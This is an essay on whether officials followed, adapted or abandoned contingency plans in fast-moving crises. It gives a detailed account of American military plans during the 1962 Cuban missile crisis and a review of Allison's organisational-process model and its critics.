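# Whether contingency plans were used or abandoned in fast-moving crises, from 1962 to 2026

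## What contingency plans contain and how they can fail to be used

A contingency plan is a document written in advance that sets out who will do what if an event happens. Armies write them for wars, governments for epidemics and floods, and banks and their regulators for bank failures. A playbook is a contingency plan written as questions, decisions and steps for officials to work through. An operation plan, or OPLAN, is a military contingency plan that assigns forces, targets and lead times to a possible operation. In a fast-moving crisis, a plan mainly saves time, because officials who settled the routine questions months earlier can act while others are still finding out whom to call.

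Having a plan may not make officials act sooner. Officials had plans available in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and in the bank failures of March 2023, but handled them very differently. In the 2008 banking crisis, they had no plan for closing a large institution. The first emergencies involving artificial intelligence, in 2025 and 2026, have again raised the question of whether plans lead officials to act sooner.

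### The parts of a plan

Most contingency plans have five components: planning assumptions, triggers, actions, legal authority, and resources with trained people to use them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) covers all five, under various headings, in *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), its guide for state and local planners. Planning assumptions are what planners take for granted about the crisis, such as which virus spreads or how many missiles there are. FEMA wants them written down because planners have to treat some guesses as facts to write a workable plan, and once the emergency begins, responders can use the list to see where to adjust. A trigger is the observable condition that should start the plan, and someone must be responsible for acting on it.

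A hypothetical river town has a two-page flood plan. The planners assume that floods come from melting snow upstream, which gives a day's warning. Their trigger is a reading of five metres on the gauge at the bridge. The mayor then orders an evacuation, and buses carry people from the low streets to a school on the hill. The town keeps twelve buses with drivers who know the route.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. The assumption of a day's warning would fail if a cloudburst over a side valley flooded the streets within two hours, and the timetable built on it would be useless. The trigger would fail if driftwood jammed the gauge at 4.6 metres while the duty officer was watching it. The actions would fail if the bus route passed under a railway bridge that was the first place to flood. The legal authority would fall short if the mayor could advise people to leave but not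 order them to. The resources and trained people would be missing if the town had handed its buses to a contractor last spring and the new drivers had never heard of the plan.

These faults need different repairs, and some are easier to find beforehand than others. A rehearsal on a dry Saturday would expose the problems with the drivers and the railway bridge. It might also reveal that the mayor lacks the necessary power, if a lawyer attended. FEMA tells planners to write down the extent and limits of a senior official's emergency authority, including when it begins and ends. A rehearsal is much less likely to expose faulty assumptions, because whoever designs it will probably start from the same snowmelt flood. FEMA recommends exercises using scenarios of varying types and sizes, which is the right remedy but easy to skip.

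### What officials do with a plan

Once the emergency comes, a plan can meet one of five fates:

- Followed as written: officials carry out the steps in the plan, in its order.
- Adapted: officials keep the plan's structure and change details to fit, as when the town's drivers take the upper road.
- Used as a menu: officials take some parts and leave the rest. The town opens the school as a shelter but never sends the buses.
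- Set aside: a plan exists and officials act without it, either because they judge it unsuitable or because nobody opens it.
- Missing: nobody wrote a plan for this kind of event.

Whether responders adapted a plan or just picked options from it is a matter of judgement, and people who took part in a response have reasons to describe it generously. Use of a plan can also vary within one response, as when the health ministry follows its chapter while the transport ministry ignores its own.

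Of the five, adaptation is the one emergency planners expect. FEMA distinguishes deliberate plans, which planners develop over weeks or months in normal conditions, from incident plans, which they produce for an actual or imminent emergency, usually by modifying a deliberate plan and replacing its assumptions with facts. FEMA says plans "are not scripts to be followed to the letter". But Riecker (2022), an emergency-management practitioner, wrote in *The Value of a Plan* that it was rare to see anyone refer to a plan during a response, and that this disuse might be the largest failure of all. That is one person's experience, though FEMA lists long, over-detailed plans that responders do not use among the common mistakes of planning teams.

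### Use, quality and outcome

People often confuse three questions about a plan: whether officials used it, whether it was good, and whether things turned out well. Any combination of answers is possible. The invented town could follow a bad plan exactly and escape because the rain stopped. It could follow a good plan and lose people to a flood larger than any plan could have handled. Or the mayor could ignore the plan, improvise well, and leave everyone believing that plans do not matter.

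Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argued for this separation. Good planning does not guarantee a good response, and poor planning does not doom one, because planners can anticipate only some of the influences on a response. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, noted that plans also serve to reassure organisations, policymakers and the public. At the extreme, this produces what the sociologist Lee Clarke called a fantasy document, a plan that could not work if anyone tried it. Crisis managers do not always keep the questions of planning and response apart. The Swedish researchers Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic identified eleven indicators that crisis managers treat as signs of good performance. According to Svensson (2024), in *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach*, all eleven fell under themes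 of rationalisation, control and following routines and plans. A manager using these indicators would rate the town's lucky escape a success on both questions, and would mark down a mayor who changed the route because it was under water.

### When following a plan pays

Because a plan can be sound and still not fit the crisis at hand, officials need some way to decide whether to follow it before they know how well it fits. A simple test needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the crisis matches the plan's assumptions. Let S be the days officials save by following the plan if it does match, and C the days they lose if it does not. The baseline for both is how fast they would move if they worked out a response from scratch. Following the plan gains S days with probability p and loses C days with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is pS − (1 − p)C. That is above zero when

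p > C / (S + C)

If officials can easily drop a plan, it is worth following even when the probability that it matches the crisis, p, is much lower. In an illustrative example not drawn from any real crisis, a matching plan saves 10 days and a mismatched one loses 15, so p must exceed 15/25, or 0.60. If officials can drop the plan easily enough that a mismatch loses only 2 days, the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. With an even chance of a match, following the first plan loses 2.5 days on average, while following the second saves 4.

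Doctors use the same arithmetic when they must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that point as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With S in place of B and C in place of H, the two formulas are identical. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a clinician who may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it is deadly and quick action matters, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious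 lung lesion.

Planners can control much of C. It grows with every step that is hard to reverse, and with the time officials take to notice that the crisis differs from the one they planned for. A written list of assumptions shortens that time, as does what FEMA calls branching, which means including an option in the plan for each major variation, such as the different tracks a hurricane might take up a coast. Riecker likewise advises planners not to plan themselves into a corner.

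Officials can also apply the test to one part of a plan at a time. Sending the town's buses to a car park on the hill causes little disruption if the flood never comes, while emptying the hospital causes a great deal. A mayor with a weak forecast is therefore right to send the buses but hold off on emptying the hospital. This works only for parts of the plan that are useful on their own, and buses are no use without somewhere to take people.

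The test is limited because a real crisis matches a plan in some respects but not others, and because a day lost at the start of an epidemic may do far more harm than a day lost later. Tired people also have to guess p in a hurry, but the guess can be less precise when the threshold is low. With S at 10 and C at 2, the result is the same whether advisers put the chance of a match at 40 or 70 per cent.

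### The plan and the planning

S and C both depend on how well officials would manage without the document, which depends partly on whether they have ever thought about the problem. Soldiers long ago distinguished having a plan from having thought the problem through. The best-known source for this distinction is Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian General Staff in the wars against Austria and France. The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy paraphrases a more careful sentence in his 1871 essay "On Strategy". WIST, a collection of sourced quotations, gives it in Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation, which says that a plan of operations does not reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". Moltke reasoned that victory or defeat in the first battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it.

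Moltke valued preparation. In a letter of 20 January 1890, translated in Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army*, he repeated that the plan of campaign changes after the first great collision, but he also insisted that a general staff "cannot be improvised on the outbreak of war". It had to exist long beforehand and work closely with the troops. His own staff prepared railway transport so thoroughly that each unit knew its deployment in advance, according to Koehler, a German officer who wrote a thesis on Moltke at the Canadian Forces College. Koehler writes that Moltke wanted every detail considered in the preparation and flexibility once the campaign was under way. The change from detailed planning to flexibility seems to come roughly when the enemy can affect events, whereas Prussia controlled its own trains.

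On 14 November 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", a statement he had heard long ago in the Army, according to the Eisenhower Library. He had used an earlier form in a 1950 letter, crediting "a very successful soldier", according to Quote Investigator research reprinted in Planet Planning's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020). In 1957 he argued that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone planned. The first thing to do is throw out the plans, he said, but people who have not been planning cannot then start work intelligently.

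He supported this with a story about the Army's staff college at Leavenworth, where officers before the First World War worked their problems on maps of Alsace-Lorraine until reformers replaced these with maps of American ground such as Gettysburg. A few years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. Joint Force Quarterly, an American military journal, concludes that the skills the officers gained counted for more than the plans they produced. That may be right, but officers who had kept using the old maps would have gained the same skills while also studying the right ground.

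Eisenhower's premise is also too strong. Many emergencies recur, and different ones often call for the same work. FEMA points out that floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all lead to evacuations and shelters, so a plan that assumes the wrong cause can still arrange the right transport. The blogger at Planet Planning, who worked in both city and military planning, called the phrase "catchy, but inaccurate" for a similar reason, arguing that having no plan means winging it. But Eisenhower was right that planning itself is important. Practice in planning helps people improvise faster, which reduces the advantage of following the document. It also helps them notice sooner when the plan doesn't fit, which reduces the harm from trying it. An organisation that buys its plan from a consultant and files it away gets neither benefit.

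### Why the evidence is hard to read

These questions are hard to settle because nobody can measure S and C directly, which would require observing the same crisis with and without the plan. If officials follow a plan and act on the third day, the number of days they saved depends on when they would have acted without it, which nobody can observe. FEMA calls inadequate plans and insufficient planning "proven contributors to failure". That is a reasonable belief, but proving it would require the missing comparison.

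Comparing crises that had plans with crises that did not is of limited use, because officials tend to follow a plan when the crisis resembles the one they expected, and those crises are often easier. Followed plans will therefore look good even if they contribute little, and abandoned plans will look bad partly because the crises were harder. Dated records are more useful if they show when officials opened a plan, what they took from it and how long the same task took others who had no plan. Such records can show that a plan saved three days on one task, but not how much those three days affected the outcome.

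The record also covers failures better than successes. Failures lead to commissions of inquiry that can collect documents and question witnesses, while a plan that worked attracts fewer questions and may leave little trace beyond the files of the people who used it. The textbook *Risk and Crisis Management* describes the extreme case, in which managers who prevent a crisis struggle to justify their role because they have no output to point to. Inquiries also start from a bad outcome and work backwards, which makes a gap in the plan easy to find, whether or not it made any difference. Eriksson and McConnell caution against rushing to vilify planners for a lack of preparation, and this hindsight is a good reason to heed them.

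## October 1962: American military plans for Cuba

Dated records of the Cuban missile crisis make it possible to follow several plans almost day by day. On 14 October 1962 a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy already had plans for bombing and invading Cuba, and senior officers wanted to carry them out, but he began with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would ship the missiles back to the Soviet Union.

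### The plans on the shelf

Admiral Robert Dennison commanded American forces in the Atlantic, an area that included Cuba. One of his staff's plans, OPLAN 308, provided for an air quarantine, in which American forces would divert specified aircraft or, in the extreme case, destroy them. It needed 72 hours to take full effect, according to The Black Vault's *Military Contingency Planning*, a declassified list that officials filed in April 1963.

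OPLAN 312 covered air strikes. *When the Russians Blinked* (Young, 1990), a Marine reservist's thesis that draws heavily on the Atlantic Command's own history, describes the plan's three categories in 1962. "Fire Hose" called for destroying selected anti-aircraft missile sites, "Shoe Black" let commanders choose targets by type, such as airfields or missile complexes, and "Scabbards" meant large-scale attacks across Cuba. By 1963 the plan had five options, the smallest of which was an attack on a single anti-aircraft site.

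OPLANs 314 and 316 were both invasions meant to overthrow Fidel Castro. OPLAN 314 called for paratroopers and marines to land together near Havana within 18 days of the order. The Marine Corps Association's *U.S. Marines, Cuba, and the Invasion that Never Was* describes OPLAN 316 as the "quick reaction" version, with paratroopers going in after five days and the marines up to three days later. According to a summary of the military's papers from April 1962, posted by The Black Vault, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called OPLAN 314 the more prudent of the two because OPLAN 316 would start with smaller forces. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* confuses the two plans, describing 314 as the invasion from peak readiness in one place and 316 in another.

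| Plan | Operation | Time from order to action |
|---|---|---|
| OPLAN 308 | Air quarantine | 72 hours |
| OPLAN 312 | Air strikes, from one anti-aircraft site to targets across Cuba | 12 to 72 hours, depending on the option (1963 version) |
| OPLAN 314 | Full invasion | 18 days |
| OPLAN 316 | Faster invasion | 5 days to the airborne assault, landings up to 3 days later; from 17 October, 7 days of air strikes and then a single combined assault |

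The invasion force included two airborne divisions, most of a Marine division, and infantry and tanks to follow them ashore. The Marine Corps Association puts the whole force at 260,000, including 150,000 ground troops.

### Preparations from 1 October

Two weeks before a U-2 photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara met the Joint Chiefs to discuss what might make military action against Cuba necessary. In a memo the next day he listed six possibilities. One was evidence that Castro had let the Soviet bloc place offensive weapons on Cuban soil, which the U-2 photographs provided. He asked for preparations and an assessment of consequences, but did not specify which plan to carry out if such evidence appeared.

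On 1 October Dennison told his naval and air commanders to be ready to carry out OPLAN 312 by 20 October. Young finds it intriguing that he did so before anyone had proof of missiles, but does not explain why. On 3 October Dennison's fleet began preparing a blockade force, and on 6 October he ordered the highest state of readiness for OPLANs 312, 314 and 316. The Navy sent fighters to Key West in Florida and built a mock Soviet anti-aircraft site for pilots to practise on. Planners from all the services met on 12 October to find ways to shorten OPLAN 314's lead time. Dennison used an amphibious exercise as cover for moving ships and troops.

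The Cuban and Soviet governments were watching the rehearsals. In April Kennedy and reporters had watched marines practise a landing in North Carolina, and the exercise planned for October was named Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. In September the CIA linked a surge in Soviet shipping to a plan to strengthen Cuba's defences against air attack and seaborne invasion. Historians disagree about why Khrushchev sent the missiles, but the visible preparations gave him and Castro reason to expect an invasion.

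On the afternoon of 15 October, while analysts were still studying the photographs, McNamara met the Joint Chiefs again. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15* is a summary, not a verbatim record, from a State Department series of notes taken in 1976 from transcripts of the Chiefs' meetings. McNamara told the Chiefs that Kennedy wanted no military action for three months and that the odds were strongly against any in the next 30 days. His main worry about OPLAN 314 was its 18 days of preparation, during which the enemy would also prepare and world pressure would mount. He compared it with Suez in 1956, when Britain and France announced that they would act and then spent a long time building up their forces. That evening officials began telephoning the news of the missiles around Washington.

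### The Chiefs' case for an air strike

Kennedy saw the photographs on the morning of 16 October. The Joint Chiefs met at ten and agreed that the armed forces had to destroy the missiles. They wanted surprise attacks on the missiles, airfields, patrol boats, anti-aircraft sites and tanks, along with reinforcements for the American base at Guantanamo Bay in eastern Cuba and preparations for an invasion. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, doubted that an invasion had to follow. He said that tying up 250,000 troops ashore would be playing Khrushchev's game. According to the Office of the Historian's notes for 16 October, the Chiefs discarded the 18-day build-up that afternoon, which left little of OPLAN 314. They also agreed that if Kennedy was willing to bomb only the medium-range missiles, they would advise him to do nothing.

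Although OPLAN 312 already existed, the staff had to work overnight when McNamara asked how many sorties, or single flights by one aircraft, each of five possible strikes would take. Their estimates ranged from 52, for the missiles and nuclear storage sites alone, to 2,002, for every significant military target, including tanks. Several days later they had to raise the figures substantially because they had not explicitly counted escorts, attacks on air defences or reconnaissance after the strikes. Taylor was furious, since the White House already had the old numbers. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he told them, according to the notes for 17 October. According to the same notes, the Chiefs put their opposition to a missiles-only strike on record partly because they might be blamed if things went wrong.

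On 18 October new photographs showed permanent sites for longer-range missiles, and Taylor changed his mind about invasion. He said air strikes were no longer enough and occupation was the only answer. According to that day's notes, the Chiefs agreed that the minimum should be a strike on all significant targets, without diplomatic preliminaries, and a complete blockade. The notes for 19 October show that they gave Kennedy much the same advice that morning, adding that he might give the British prime minister two hours' notice. When Taylor described the State Department's idea of a selective blockade against offensive weapons, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said it would be "sure disaster".

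### Putting the quarantine together

At first the Chiefs had discussed a blockade only as an addition to bombing. On 17 October Taylor reported that Kennedy's advisers generally thought a blockade would require a declaration of war. That day his assistant, Colonel Julian Ewell, listed blockade plans, rules of engagement and the time needed to set up a blockade among the subjects that needed more thought, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department removed the legal obstacle on 19 October, when he told the advisers that Kennedy needed no declaration of war, according to *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, by CIA director John McCone.

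At 9.30 on the morning of 20 October, McNamara told Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, to write the policy papers, scenario and instructions for a limited blockade by 1.30 that afternoon. LeMay was to do the same for an air strike. Anderson objected that a blockade would be "locking the barn door after the horse had been stolen" and would bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union rather than Cuba, according to the notes for that day. He wrote the papers anyway, and they were ready by 1.45.

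That afternoon, McNamara argued to Kennedy that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack, which was contrary to American tradition, and be less likely to provoke a Soviet response that could escalate to general war, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). He conceded that it would cause political trouble at home and might make the United States look weaker. Kennedy also objected that more missiles would become operational during the blockade. He chose it anyway, and asked the Chiefs to be ready for an air strike as well. Taylor told the Chiefs that evening, "This was not one of our better days."

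According to the Navy Department Library's account, the fleet did not carry out the quarantine under the order prepared for its invasion plans. The blockade force it began assembling on 3 October was part of the invasion in OPLANs 314 and 316, and order 41-62 assigned the ships to Joint Task Force 122. Dennison dissolved that task force on 19 October. Young identifies the replacement as order 45-62, which put the commander of the Second Fleet in charge. The Marine Corps Association's account is less exact in saying that Kennedy "adopted from OPLAN 314-61 the naval quarantine course of action".

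The Navy's version is more reliable because it comes from the Chief of Naval Operations' own report and the order numbers support it. The Marine Corps Association's account also describes Kennedy postponing offensive action for at least 90 days, which doesn't fit his instruction of 21 October to be ready to bomb from the next morning. The two accounts are still compatible on the ships coming from the invasion plans. The Navy says that working out the force 20 days early "had expedited greatly" the quarantine, because the force's composition hardly changed.

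The blockade's purpose and rules were new. Anderson's paper limited it to offensive weapons, at first letting fuel through, and put it within the framework of the Organization of American States, the regional body of the United States and Latin American countries. According to the notes for 21 October, officials settled that day on the word "quarantine", which left them room to escalate to a blockade. The Navy's standing rules let local commanders decide when to use force to make a ship submit to a search, but Kennedy and his advisers were closely involved in those decisions to give the Soviets as much time as possible to react. McNamara and the Pentagon's general counsel spent part of 22 October making the instructions "air tight", according to the National Security Archive's day-by-day companion collection (2012).

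The quarantine took effect at ten in the morning, Washington time, on 24 October, four days after McNamara gave Anderson his assignment. Diplomacy took up part of that time. Kennedy had wanted to speak to the country on 21 October, but his advisers persuaded him to wait a day so that the military could prepare and the State Department could tell allies. He then allowed more time for the Organization of American States to vote. Young describes a line of twelve stations, 47 miles apart, on an arc 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. A situation report held by the National Security Archive shows ships on nine of the twelve as the quarantine began. On 26 October sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, found sulphur, asbestos and trucks, and let it go. Officials wrote much of the quarantine a few hours before they needed it. By the time of the boarding, for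 example, McNamara had asked for ways to tighten the blockade, and two officers had produced a list in three hours.

### The air-strike estimate

The day after he chose the blockade, Kennedy heard the case for bombing from General Walter Sweeney, the head of the Tactical Air Command. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records Sweeney's plan for about 100 sorties against five anti-aircraft sites and three airfields near the missiles, and another 250 against the launchers, with six aircraft to each. If Kennedy also wanted the Soviet-built fighters and bombers destroyed, as Sweeney strongly recommended, the total would be 500. Four days earlier, the staff had estimated 104 sorties for a similar list of targets.

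Sweeney was certain the strike would be "successful", but he did not expect it to destroy every known missile, and Taylor said the best they could offer was 90 per cent. Intelligence officers assumed there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30, so destroying 90 per cent of the known missiles would still leave about 21. Between eight and twelve missiles were already operational and could be fired on two and a half to four hours' notice, including a countdown of 20 to 40 minutes at the end. The first wave of bombers would give ten minutes' warning and the second wave forty, so a crew that was already well prepared could in principle launch before the second wave arrived.

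The political scientist Graham Allison, who developed his model of how organisations behave partly from this crisis, gave an influential explanation for Kennedy's doubts about bombing. He argued that the Air Force had relied on an old plan that treated the missiles as more mobile than they were, which made a limited strike look less promising than it was. Historians now have records that Allison lacked, and his account needs correcting. The sortie figures came from an overnight calculation on 17 October, and they grew because the staff had left out escorts and attacks on air defences. The 90 per cent estimate, which LeMay also gave, dates from the first week of the crisis. The larger shortfall came from the missiles that nobody had found. On 19 October, McCone already doubted that the photographs showed them all.

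The missiles' mobility did come up in the briefing, but as an argument for striking quickly. According to McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, Taylor and McNamara said that any warning might lead the Soviets to move missiles to unknown places. Taylor concluded that Kennedy should bomb the next morning, without warning. Allison's suspicion of the military's figures still has some basis, since the Chiefs disliked small strikes from the start and their estimates kept growing.

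Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, objected that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor and might lead to general nuclear war. Sweeney, Taylor and McNamara told the president that strikes on later days would have to follow the first, and that these would lead "inevitably" to an invasion. He could try the blockade without committing himself to further action, but he told them to be ready to bomb on Monday 22 October or any day that week.

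### The last weekend and the rule about U-2s

The Chiefs' advice barely changed during the week. On the morning of Saturday 27 October, LeMay proposed a "simple paper" recommending the full OPLAN 312 followed by OPLAN 316. McNamara told the Chiefs that he would accept a recommendation to strike after a reasonable period if work on the missiles did not stop, but not one to attack "now". They settled on a strike by Monday at the latest. According to the JFK Library's record of that day's meeting of Kennedy's advisers, Taylor presented the Chiefs' recommendation for a major air strike on Monday, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once, and an invasion seven days later. Robert Kennedy responded "Well, I'm surprised!", though everyone in the room had heard the recommendation many times by then.

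Four days earlier the government had made a smaller plan for the loss of a U-2. On the morning of 23 October the Chiefs proposed to keep flying one or two missions a day if Soviet or Cuban forces shot one down. After a second loss they would judge whether the rate of losses was bearable. If it was not, they would attack every anti-aircraft missile site and resume the flights. At 11.25 Taylor came back from the White House with "somewhat different guidance", according to the Office of the Historian's notes for 23 October. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a site shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack that site. This response was quicker and narrower than the one the Chiefs had proposed, and they passed the guidance on to Dennison.

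Shortly after two o'clock on 27 October, an officer told the Chiefs that a U-2 over Cuba was 30 to 40 minutes overdue. Another U-2 had gone missing off Alaska earlier that day, an episode Scott Sagan later examined in his research on alert procedures. By six, all but two of the other reconnaissance planes over Cuba had reported coming under fire, and an intercepted message indicated that the Cubans had recovered the U-2's wreckage and a body, so the condition in the rule had plainly been met.

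According to the notes for 27 October, Taylor asked the Chiefs whether to destroy a site. LeMay, who wanted to bomb the whole island on Monday, said no because it would invite retaliation, with "little to gain and a lot to lose". General Earle Wheeler of the Army agreed, because Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles in reply. Taylor said they had all recommended retaliation on 23 October and asked why it was less wise now. The note-taker added that Taylor had misremembered, and the earlier record supports this, since the Chiefs had wanted to wait for a second loss.

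Kennedy did not apply the rule. He ordered the next day's reconnaissance to go ahead without fighter escort. If anyone fired on those planes, the military was to be ready either for a general response or for an attack on the site responsible, and he would choose between them the next day. The Chiefs dropped U-2 flights for the following day, and the staff arranged to photograph Cuba from outside the range of the anti-aircraft missiles.

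The rule of 23 October was made with an isolated incident at the start of a blockade in mind. On the 27th, photographs showed missiles on their launchers with the covers off, and a general strike was perhaps two days away. Bombing one site then could have warned the others of what was coming, or set off the larger war before either government had decided on it. If the shootings had gone on, Kennedy would have faced the same choice on Sunday with less time to wait. The Chiefs were meeting on Sunday morning, with LeMay pressing to see Kennedy about a Monday attack, when someone passed round a report of Moscow radio's broadcast. According to the notes for 28 October, Khrushchev had ordered the bases dismantled in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also promised to remove American missiles from Turkey later.

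### What the planners did not know

The invasion plan stayed in place into November because LeMay suspected the withdrawal might be a charade. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy in a memo that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. If the Cubans did, the United States would respond at once with overwhelming nuclear force. He could not estimate the casualties, because nobody had experience of such a battle.

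American intelligence never identified the nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive. On 20 October the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Chiefs that it had no evidence of nuclear warheads on the island. Five days later analysts spotted launchers for the Luna, a short-range rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead, but American policymakers did not learn until 1992 that its warheads had already arrived. Soviet forces also had nuclear-armed cruise missiles 15 miles from Guantanamo, which the American plans called for reinforcing before any strike.

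The estimate of Soviet troops was also wrong. In September the CIA thought there might be as many as 20,000 Soviet military personnel in Cuba, filling in until Cubans could take over the equipment. Soviet officials later put the number at about 42,000. The planners had therefore prepared to fight a Cuban army with some Soviet help, but the landing force would have faced a large Soviet army as well.

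They based their casualty forecast on these assumptions and on there being no nuclear explosions. Young reports a forecast total of more than 18,000 killed, wounded, missing, sick and injured in about the first ten days. The Marine Corps Association gives 18,484 killed, which looks like a misreading of the same estimate. Dennison's planners had seen at least part of the danger. The Army commander under him realised that the troops in OPLAN 314's first assault would be extremely vulnerable to nuclear strikes, and this was a main reason the Chiefs ordered work on 314 to stop on 26 October.

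Following the plan would very probably have been worse than what Kennedy did. By the Chiefs' own figures, an air strike at the time they preferred would have missed some 20 missiles, and the invasion they expected to follow would have met weapons they did not know about. The threshold test, which counts the days lost to a mismatched plan, cannot account for a nuclear exchange. But the plans Kennedy left unused may still have helped him, because actual troop movements made the threat of attack credible. Young thinks it probable that a blockade without the threat of air strikes or invasion could have kept new missiles out but could not have removed those already there.

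### What became of each plan

Nobody seems to have used OPLAN 308. The notes of the Chiefs' meetings from 16 to 21 October, when the blockade was taking shape, don't mention it, and on 18 October the deputy secretary of defense asked the Chiefs for the pros and cons of blockading aircraft as if the question were new. Kennedy set OPLAN 312 aside but kept it ready. OPLAN 314 was discarded in favour of 316. Officials used the alerts and troop movements from OPLAN 316 but not the assault. They also took the list of ships from the blockade order written for the invasion plans. The U-2 rule was set aside on the first day it applied.

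Advance preparation saved the most time in moving forces. Because Dennison had been preparing since 1 October, Kennedy could have ordered the air strike for the morning of 22 October, six days after he saw the photographs. The invasion's lead time fell from 18 days to seven, and on 21 October Kennedy's advisers told the services to cut it to five. Dennison had asked for a Marine brigade from the Pacific on 8 October. A week later the Chiefs were told that a smaller Marine force from the West Coast would need 20 days' notice before an 18-day voyage. The brigade got its orders on 23 October and left California four days later, with 9,000 marines on 20 ships. Its ships had begun to gather on 19 October, so preparation took about eight days, well under the 20 forecast for the smaller force.

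Some of the gaps in the plans appeared only when people began to carry them out. Dennison's staff found that they had too few landing ships for OPLAN 316, so they took eleven out of reserve and chartered others. Air defence commanders around Key West had two conflicting sets of rules about when to fire. The Army's task force did not finish moving to Georgia until 1 November. If Kennedy had bombed Cuba on Monday 29 October, as the Chiefs advised, the landings would have come around 5 November. The marines from California, who needed 18 days to sail there, would have arrived about nine days after the landings.

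Kennedy and his advisers argued over what to do from 16 to 20 October, and the plans did little to shorten the debate. In that time Taylor went from doubting an invasion to wanting one, and Katzenbach removed the legal objection to a blockade. The preparations made it easier to take that time, because ships and aircraft were already moving into position while the advisers talked.

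## From 1971: research on when people follow prepared procedures

In October 1962 the US Navy had ships ready for a quarantine of Cuba because officers had already picked them for an invasion, but officials had to write most of the quarantine's rules in a few days. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison, then at Harvard, used the crisis to argue that governments mostly do what their organisations already know how to do. The book became a standard work on foreign policy. Other researchers have since looked at prepared procedures in nuclear alerts, oil spills and operating theatres.

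### Choosing from what organisations can already do

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the paper that preceded the book, proposed an organisational-process model of government. Most analysts had explained a government's actions as if one person had chosen them to reach a goal. In Allison's model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations, each with standard operating procedures, which are simple rules that let hundreds of people act together. Soldiers rehearse clusters of these rules until they can carry out a whole action, such as fighting an enemy unit. Allison called each cluster a program, and an organisation's list of programs its repertoire. A leader can choose among programs and combine them, but cannot order one that nobody has learned.

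In July 1914, by Allison's account, Tsar Nicholas II had only two options, full mobilisation or none. The Russian staff had prepared no workable plan for mobilising against Austria alone. When Nicholas ordered a partial mobilisation anyway, his generals talked him into a full one. Officials who pick and choose from a plan can likewise leave things out but cannot add anything their organisations are unable to do.

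Routines also affect what leaders know and when. No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October 1962, and Allison attributed the timing of the missiles' discovery to the intelligence agencies' routines. Kennedy thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later.

Allison concluded that the best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. His example was Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941 the American commander there had a war warning and reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, yet the Navy in Hawaii did almost exactly what it had done the day before. Allison accepted that standard procedures work better on average than treating every case afresh, but he thought they did badly in unusual cases, and crises are unusual almost by definition.

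The record of the Cuban missile crisis supports him only in part. The ships for the quarantine were provided under existing procedures, but most of its rules were not drawn from them, and records released later contradict his explanation of the air-strike estimate.

### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, went after the model's logic and mostly left the history alone. Allison had reasoned that people with limited time and attention use simple rules, and that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. Bendor and Hammond denied the second step. Take the rule

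x(t+1) = 3.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t))

and start at 0.4. The next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and they never settle down. Anyone who saw only the numbers would think they were random. Chess, which Allison used as an image of limited choice, has six kinds of piece and more possible games than anyone could ever play.

Their other examples are closer to emergency planning. A disaster-relief agency could work entirely by routine and still be hard to predict, because disasters differ. Many rules take the form "if this happens, do that", and organisations often describe the "if" loosely, so two rules may apply to the same event. An outsider who has read both cannot tell which one officials will use, which is a familiar problem with triggers in contingency plans.

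Bendor and Hammond also argued that organisations can do better than the people in them. The Navy's Polaris missile project had several teams work separately on one key component. If n teams work independently and each has a chance p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three teams that each have a 50 per cent chance, it is 87.5 per cent.

Allison took many of his ideas from Herbert Simon, who had a much higher opinion of routines. Simon wrote that habit lets people handle familiar things without thinking, which frees their attention for what is new. Bendor and Hammond traced the disagreement to different baselines. Allison implicitly compared organisations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, while Simon compared them with ordinary people working alone. Bendor and Hammond asked how well the United States could have run the blockade if it had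 had to invent every procedure on the spot. The threshold test for following a plan uses something like Simon's baseline.

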